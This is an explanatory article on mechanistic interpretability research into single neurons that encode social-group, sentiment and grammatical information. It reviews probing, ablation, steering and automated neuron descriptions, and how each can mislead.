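# Reading social and group information from single neurons in deep networks

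## What it means for a neuron to encode a social group

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer consists of units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells, and each neuron produces one number. Training improves the network's outputs by adjusting its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Nobody chooses what each neuron responds to, which is a by-product of training. Some neurons respond to facts about people, such as the gender of a face, the language of a sentence, or a word that names an ethnic group.

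Researchers study such neurons partly because of a gap in research on bias. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, observe that most research on demographic bias compares a model's outputs across groups and treats the model itself as a black box. Such a comparison can show that a model handles two patients differently, but not where in the computation the difference arises. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to locate it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept, such as gender or Spanish, and look for the parts that correspond to it. Much of the work on social groups is concept-based, so the researchers choose their categories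 before they measure anything.

### Neurons in image networks and language models

The simplest kind of neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a fixed function. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is about 0.67. The fixed function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron outputs 0.67. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. The output is called the neuron's activation for that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

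Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, need a slightly different definition of a neuron. Their basic unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, computing the same weighted sum at each position. This produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, but the papers that Feucht and Bau discuss mostly count the filter as one neuron. To compare photographs, a researcher must then reduce the map to one number, such as its average or maximum.

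Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between positions. The neurons are in the MLP (or feed-forward) layers, which work on each position separately. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by weights, and "writes" to it when it adds the result back in.

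What an MLP layer writes is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) vⱼ

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position, rescaled to a standard size. The activation of neuron j is aⱼ(x), a single number that depends on the text. The output vector vⱼ is a list of numbers as long as the residual stream, and it is fixed once training ends. The neuron therefore writes the same vector on every input, scaled by its activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer and found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for a layer's total output was not the top token for any single neuron in that layer. Each neuron usually makes a small contribution, which is added to those of hundreds of others.

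There is still a reason to look at neurons one by one. Elhage and colleagues note that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Rotating the space of neurons generally would change it, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neuron a natural candidate for a meaningful unit, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron is meaningful.

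Many current open models use a gated neuron, in a form called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

a(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. The first factor works roughly like a switch, and the second supplies a size and a sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the activation can therefore be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. A neuron whose output vector favours Spanish words can, on some inputs, push the model away from them.

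### Property, knowledge and stereotype

"Group information" can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence. Hu and colleagues study lines in hospital records such as one noting that a patient required a Spanish interpreter. A neuron might respond to the mention of Spanish, in which case it tracks a property of the input, as does a neuron that responds to the gender of a face or the language of a sentence. A neuron might instead encode knowledge about a group, for instance that Spanish is the main language of Mexico, or that Li and Huang are Chinese surnames. Or it might encode a stereotyped association that affects the output, so that the model's estimate of some medical risk goes up only because the record mentions an interpreter.

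Only the last of these is a bias in the ordinary sense. A translation system has to register which language it is translating, and a neuron that does so is no cause for concern. In practice, though, the categories are hard to separate. Among the neurons that Hu and colleagues picked out in three language models, some favour plain group labels, one favours Chinese surnames, and others favour racial slurs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B favours "Jamaica", "Caribbean", "Trinidad" and "Jazz". Whether that reflects knowledge or a stereotype depends on what the model does with it, which a list of words cannot show. Even a neuron for a slur might help a moderation system recognise abuse or help a chatbot produce it.

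To tell which case they are looking at, researchers need to know what activates the neuron, what it passes to later layers, and what changes when they alter it.

### What makes it fire

The direct method is to run many inputs through the network and record the neuron's activation for each. Geva, Schuster and colleagues did this for 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 stretches of text with the highest activations and asked graduate students to look for patterns that appeared in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. One neuron in the top layer fired for passages about television shows. But 25 examples from an entire training set show only a neuron's highest activations, and the neuron may do something quite different at moderate ones.

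Selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to one category of input than to others. One simple measure is the difference between its average activations for two categories, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of its activations within a category.

A linear probe extends the comparison to many neurons at once. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a text is in German. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction, a weighted combination of neurons or residual-stream coordinates, along which the property varies. Feucht and Bau describe a variant by Wes Gurnee and coauthors that restricts the probe to a few neurons, or just one, to find the single neuron that best separates German from everything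 else. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

### What it writes

In its last step, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same multiplication to vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and found that they often gave sensible guesses at the next word. This technique is called the logit lens. Applied to a single neuron's output vector, it ranks the tokens that the neuron promotes, without needing any input text. Hu and colleagues found "Latin", "latino" and "Latina" near the top of the ranking for one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary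 Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that single output vectors often promote a concept that people can recognise.

The logit lens works best near the end of the network. In the 16-layer model, Geva, Schuster and colleagues checked whether the top token for a neuron's output vector matched the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest triggering text. In the first ten layers it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The technique also fails on some models: *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it produced no plausible predictions for BLOOM or GPT-Neo. And it captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers may use the neuron's output in other ways, and nostalgebraist cautioned from the start that the lens shows "some of what is going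 on, not all of it."

A neuron can also reduce the signal it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models. In the early-middle layers they found many "enrichment" neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it. Later layers tended towards "depletion" neurons, which detect a direction and remove it. A depletion neuron could fire reliably on signs of Spanish and weaken them, so anyone who looked only at its activations would wrongly conclude that it strengthens them.

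### What changes when someone alters it

Ablation means setting a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and seeing how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs of scenes, in which one unit responds to snow. Removing that unit cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. In another network, which generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels.

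In steering, researchers raise, lower or reverse activations to change the output in a chosen way. Turning up door units in an image generator added doors to its pictures, but only where a door made sense and not in the sky, so a neuron's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used their findings about output vectors to reduce toxic language from GPT-2 by almost half. Hu and colleagues intervene more strongly, multiplying a neuron's positive activations by a factor such as −5 so that the neuron strongly subtracts what it would normally add.

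Interventions give the best evidence that a neuron matters to the output, but both large effects and null results can be misleading. The network may never produce an activation five times its normal size and of the wrong sign by itself, so a large effect can show what the neuron is able to do without showing what it usually does. If removing a neuron changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

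### Local and distributed codes

The number of neurons that carry the information matters. In a local code, one or a few neurons encode a property, while in a distributed code, a pattern across many neurons encodes it and each neuron contributes only weakly.

Suppose researchers want to use a layer of 100 neurons to tell apart two equally common groups of inputs, such as photographs of men and of women. Within each group, each neuron's activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for one group and 0.2 for the other. The best rule for a single neuron puts the threshold halfway, at 0.1, and is right 54% of the time. Someone who inspected these neurons one at a time would probably conclude that none of them had anything to do with gender.

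When the 100 activations are added together, the averages of the two groups are 20 apart. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of the square root of 100, to 10. The averages are therefore two standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies correctly 84% of the time.

A layer with a local code could reach the same 84% with one neuron that separates the groups by two standard deviations and 99 that carry no information about gender. A probe would score equally well on both layers, but ablation would distinguish them. Removing the one informative neuron from the local code drops accuracy to chance, while removing any one neuron from the distributed code lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

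This result depends heavily on the assumption that the neurons are independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, the 100 together would reach only 62%.

The extreme case of a local code is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The idea started as a humorous story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, according to Barwich's history, *The Value of Failure in Science*. Evidence reported by Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005) made it seem more plausible. They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in eight epilepsy patients to locate the source of their seizures. One unit in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her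 name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless declined to claim one cell per person, for three reasons. Some units responded to more than one individual or object. A recording session of about half an hour could cover only a tiny share of everything a patient might recognise. Finally, if a cell responded to just one thing in the world, that thing would be very unlikely to appear among the ninety or so pictures shown, so finding any matches suggests that each cell responds to several things. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite estimates that up to a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help represent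 a given concept, and that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 concepts. Both figures are upper bounds. Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) also reject the idea of one cell per person in the title of their paper, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, where "sparse" means that a small group of cells responds.

A published commentary on Barwich's article rejects the distinction, arguing that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing. Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the original discoverers, has since come to question this line of work. The Halle Berry cell has still had a lasting influence on AI, most directly by inspiring a search for similar neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

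### Neurons with several meanings

When a concept cell responds to two things, they are often related. Rey and colleagues mention one that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in *Friends*. Artificial neurons often respond to several things with no apparent connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons complicate all the evidence above, because one might pass a test for Spanish text and also fire for something the test left out.

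One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. If only a few features are present in any one input, as the hypothesis assumes, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference. Each neuron would then help represent many features. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether real networks work this way to any great extent.

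Sparse autoencoders, the main tool developed from the hypothesis, are smaller networks that researchers train on the activations of the original network. The encoder converts each set of activations into values for a much longer list of features, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from those values. Training favours accurate rebuilding while keeping most features at zero on any given input. Each feature has its own direction in the original network's activations, so researchers can study it much as they would a neuron, by collecting the inputs that activate it, running its direction through the logit lens, and turning it up or down. Sharkey and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features.

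## The sentiment neuron, and whether selective neurons matter

The sentiment neuron is a unit in a 2017 language model whose value tracks whether a review is favourable. It became a standard example of a neuron with a clear meaning. Later experiments raised the objection that a neuron can respond strongly to a category without having much effect on what the network does. This objection applies equally to neurons for gender or ethnicity.

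### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, a common design before transformers, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updates 4,096 numbers that serve as its memory of the text so far, and predicts the next byte. Each of these numbers counts as a neuron. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

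To see what the network had learned, the researchers ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the values of its 4,096 neurons after the last byte, and trained a linear classifier on those values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They penalized the classifier for the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used "surprisingly few" neurons, and one of them predicted sentiment almost by itself. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of that neuron's final values had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on that neuron's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%.

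The neuron could also influence the model's output, not just track its input. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value at +1 and had the model write reviews, the model wrote praise. At −1, it wrote mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

Accuracy was 92.30% with the sentiment neuron alone and 92.88% with all 4,096 neurons, so the other 4,095 add little to what the sentiment neuron supplies. They could still hold the same information a second time, so the small gap doesn't support Radford and colleagues' inference that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in that one neuron.

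Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retraining it. They used four sets of reviews, and the table gives the percentage each classifier got right.

| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
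| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point on three datasets and didn't change it on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them did better than a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. The sentiment neuron is still unusual, since it does nearly as well by itself as 100 typical neurons together, but the same information is also present elsewhere in the network.

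This ablation changed only the classifier and left the language model intact. It therefore shows where sentiment can be found in the network, but not how much the model relies on the neuron when it predicts text. The earlier experiment with generated reviews is relevant to that question, and Donnelly and Roegiest's result does not contradict it.

They also found a weakness in reading the network's state only at the end of a text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole sentence still scored 89.13%. The final state mostly reflects the latest words, and Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, so "the sentiment of the review" is too broad a label for what the neuron tracks.

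Later work on transformers describes sentiment as less concentrated in a single neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a sentiment direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with several neurons writing to it. One responds to phrases such as "not hesitate", and another to "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative. Each handles only a few ways of expressing sentiment, and none is a general sentiment neuron.

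### Selectivity and damage

To ask whether selective neurons matter in general, researchers needed a score for selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes. The index requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, and one neuron averages 3 for cats and 1 across the other nine. Its index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to all ten classes scores 0.

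The index doesn't measure some things that might matter. A neuron that averages 0.03 for cats and 0.01 for the rest also scores 0.5, although its output is a hundred times smaller. A neuron that averages 2 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five scores only 0.38, although it divides the classes perfectly into two halves.

Morcos and colleagues computed the index for every unit in three image networks, set units to zero one at a time, and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. If selective units mattered more, removing them would raise the error more. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095 (on a scale from −1 to 1), which is close to no relationship. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most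 of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units "may be misleading". They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, such as "cat", and that a neuron selective for a feature, such as fur, might behave differently.

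Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but objected that it hides large losses in individual classes. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, in which one unit responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

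The same arithmetic applies to social groups. If a group appears in 2% of the test photographs, a network can lose 20 points of accuracy on that group while its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

With so many classes, removing anything might hurt one of them badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found that removing these did less damage to the worst-hit class. They also tried to predict from a unit's selectivity which class its removal would hurt most, and were right 38% of the time, far better than chance among 365 classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review that shares two authors with the original study, reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest loss in any class. Many selective units were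 unimportant, though some were critical to a class.

Evidence from language networks was similarly mixed. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied recurrent networks that translate or predict text. They trained a linear probe to label each word's part of speech and ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights. They expected such rankings might one day help people find neurons for "sensitive attributes like gender, race or politeness".

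In the English translation network, the probe was right 93.5% of the time with all the neurons. When the researchers silenced all but the top tenth of the ranking, it scored 69.8%, against 15.8% with only the bottom tenth, so the ranking meant something. But when they trained a new probe on the bottom tenth alone, it scored 80.6%. Even the neurons that had looked least relevant carried a good deal of information. (Giving each word its most frequent label would score 91.6%, so the probes may largely have been picking up which word was present.)

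Some properties were concentrated in fewer neurons than others. A couple of neurons were enough for the names of months, while information about nouns and locations was spread across dozens.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without using any linguistic category. They trained several copies of the network on different data and looked for neurons that behaved alike across copies. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered the translator's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality out of 100, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons chosen by the part-of-speech ranking hurt translation less than removing those chosen by the cross-copy ranking, so a neuron's usefulness to a probe was a weaker guide to its importance than its similarity to neurons in other copies. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent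 Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer, Pythia-160M. Removing the 2,672 neurons that had close counterparts in GPT-2 hurt Pythia's predictions far more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

### Why removing one neuron can mislead

Part of the disagreement comes from redundancy. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for a photograph of a woman and 0 for a photograph of a man, and a later layer answers "woman" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. For a photograph of a woman, removing one neuron leaves a sum of 2 and removing two leaves a sum of 1, so the answer changes only when all three are removed. Testing the neurons one at a time would give each an importance of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the three together.

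Removing neurons in groups can reveal this, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added neuron. The experiments in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cover every subset of a small set, such as all 512 subsets of nine neurons involved in adding a plural "s". A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many subsets to try.

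Another problem with ablation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, is that it removes a neuron the rest of the network learned to depend on during training. A drop in accuracy therefore cannot show whether the network needed a selective neuron or could have learned to do equally well without one.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

To answer that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training itself. Training normally minimizes a loss, a measure of the network's errors. They added a second term, called a regularizer:

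loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index)

The average runs over the units in each layer and then over the layers, except the final one, which has to be selective because it outputs the class. Training reduces selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then increases the loss, and raises it when α is positive.

Without the regularizer, ResNet18, an image network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even when they cut selectivity to a third of its normal level, accuracy was no worse than without the regularizer. In a second network, on a simpler task, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by roughly two percentage points. Using the regularizer to increase selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength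 they tried, and ResNet18's accuracy eventually fell to about 25%.

A network might satisfy the regularizer by moving selectivity into combinations of neurons, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. So these networks could classify images without much of their selectivity, at least in the earlier layers.

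That left open why networks learn selective neurons at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a larger image network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few, except in the last part of the network. Suppressing selectivity with a penalty from the start of training kept the network less accurate for as long as the penalty stayed on, but suppressing it only from the end of the first epoch did almost no harm.

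Removing selective neurons also did more damage early in training than late, but removing random neurons did even more damage at every stage. In the last part of the network, however, selective neurons stayed important throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that many selective neurons in a trained image network are left over from early training, and cautioned that language networks might differ.

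### What a test of importance requires

A selective neuron, like an accurate probe, shows only that information is present, so its importance has to be tested separately. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a strong test in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If single neurons matter because of their selectivity, removing one should harm performance on inputs that contain its feature, and removing a more selective neuron should do more harm. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a selective direction across many neurons should do more harm than removing any single neuron. For a neuron that responds to women's faces, a researcher would count errors on photographs of women separately, then compare the effects of removing the neuron and removing a gender direction.

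Recent experiments on language models have included more of these comparisons, with varied results. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that distinguish two senses of a word such as "match" or "light". In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing matched groups of other neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much, and the changes themselves were tiny.

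*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) covers neurons selective for the parts of a sentence that identify who acted and when. Removing the "when" neurons and then fine-tuning the model lowered its score on the "when" role by 2.4% to 4.9%. In a medium-sized model, removing the "who" neurons raised the score on the "who" role by 14.4%, although that figure comes from a single training run.

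Removing neurons has clearer effects when researchers choose the neurons by their estimated contribution to the output instead of by what the neurons respond to. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing neurons chosen this way for one grammar-related task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains, such as physical reasoning, by less than 0.5%.

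Even a direct measurement of importance can be unreliable for a single neuron. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares neurons' importance scores for reasoning across two separate halves of the same set of inputs. For single neurons, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.059, so a neuron that looked important on one half usually did not on the other. For groups of about 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781. A narrower property than reasoning may be easier to attribute to a single neuron, but this result is a good reason to repeat any single-neuron ablation on new inputs.

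## A BERT neuron that changed meaning with the dataset

Researchers usually name a neuron after the texts that activate it most, so the name can depend on which texts they searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong. They gave BERT, a transformer from Google that turns sentences into vectors, 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text, and they represented each sentence by the final layer's vector at that marker. They call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons.

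Neuron 221 had a clear meaning in each collection tested. Among the Quora questions, it was most active for ones about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, it responded to sentences that open with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, it responded to characters taking out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

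To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the ten that scored highest along a random direction, which mixes all 768 coordinates, or ten sentences drawn at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
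|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences nearly always had something in common, but that was just as true for random directions as for neurons. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Some patterns concerned social groups. The annotators' labels for the question-answering passages include "Histories of ethnic groups" and "Africa (mostly Somalia)", so someone looking for an ethnicity neuron in those passages would have found candidates.

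### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a subject. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. As a result, the sentences furthest along the same direction are questions about songs in one dataset and sentences about dated events in another.

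Unusual sentences made the illusion worse. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted without these outliers. The annotators were another source of error, since one reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

Some neurons did keep their meaning across collections. For 915 common tokens, the researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The tokens with the most such neurons include "god" (76 neurons) and "she"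 (70). So BERT's neurons carry some information related to religion and gender in every collection, but that information is spread over dozens of neurons.

These neurons are residual-stream coordinates, so it is not surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better, but the experiment still shows that a clear pattern in a unit's top sentences from one dataset is weak evidence of what that unit represents.

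### Encoding a property and using it

A linear probe avoids the need for human judgement, but it has other problems. Dalvi and colleagues judged their ranking of neurons by how accurate a probe was when it used only the top-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe.

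They separated the two in multilingual BERT, again treating its 768 coordinates as neurons. The task was to predict grammatical properties, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages. They compared three rankings of the neurons. The first used a linear probe's weights, as Dalvi and colleagues had. The second came from a "Gaussian" probe, which fits bell curves to the activations and adds the most helpful neuron at each step. The third, which they call Probeless, ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, for example, masculine and feminine words. They then gave each ranking to both probes, along with reversed and random rankings.

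In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, good rankings beat random ones, which beat reversed ones, as they should. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own. Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising individual words, so a high score did not necessarily mean the ranking was good.

To test whether BERT uses the neurons that each ranking favours, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked ones and looked at which word BERT then predicted. For a masculine Spanish word, they shifted each chosen neuron j towards its average for feminine words:

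new activation = old activation + αⱼ × (feminine average − masculine average)

The factor αⱼ runs from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. If these neurons encode grammatical gender, shifting them should make BERT predict the same word in the other gender. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and in 37% of all cases the error was the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of those errors was the right word with the wrong gender.

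Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings with the probes, but it did best here. In the last layer it reached 35% with 60 neurons, while the linear ranking reached 26% with 130 and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 110. So the neurons most useful for detecting a property with a probe are not always the ones that best control it. However, a shift of up to eight times the normal difference is a drastic intervention. Grammatical gender also differs from social gender, since even the Spanish word for "table" is feminine.

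### Testing written descriptions

In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of neurons by having GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on the texts that most activated it. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten extracts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

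In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each description, they put words and phrases that fitted it into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and checked whether those fitted the description.

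The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted GPT-4's descriptions of them, and only 50% of the tokens that made them fire fitted those descriptions. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists. It fired for Einstein but not for Stephen Hawking, and it also fired in a sentence about a software engineer. Descriptions paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's descriptions captured some of what activated the neurons.

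Descriptions with these errors still scored high because the test used so few extracts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random extracts. If one extract in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. A description that names two ethnic groups when the neuron responds to only one would go undetected in the same way.

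Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks involved verb tenses and capital cities. Replacing neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as replacing random neurons, except on tasks with numbers. Replacing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens changed the answers much more often, but only when the neurons were replaced in large groups. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

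Later work has found problems with the scores themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. The score from a good measure should fall when someone randomly deletes half of the concept's labels or adds labels where the concept is absent. Only five measures passed both tests. OpenAI's mixture of top and random extracts failed, as did the difference between a neuron's average activations with and without the concept.

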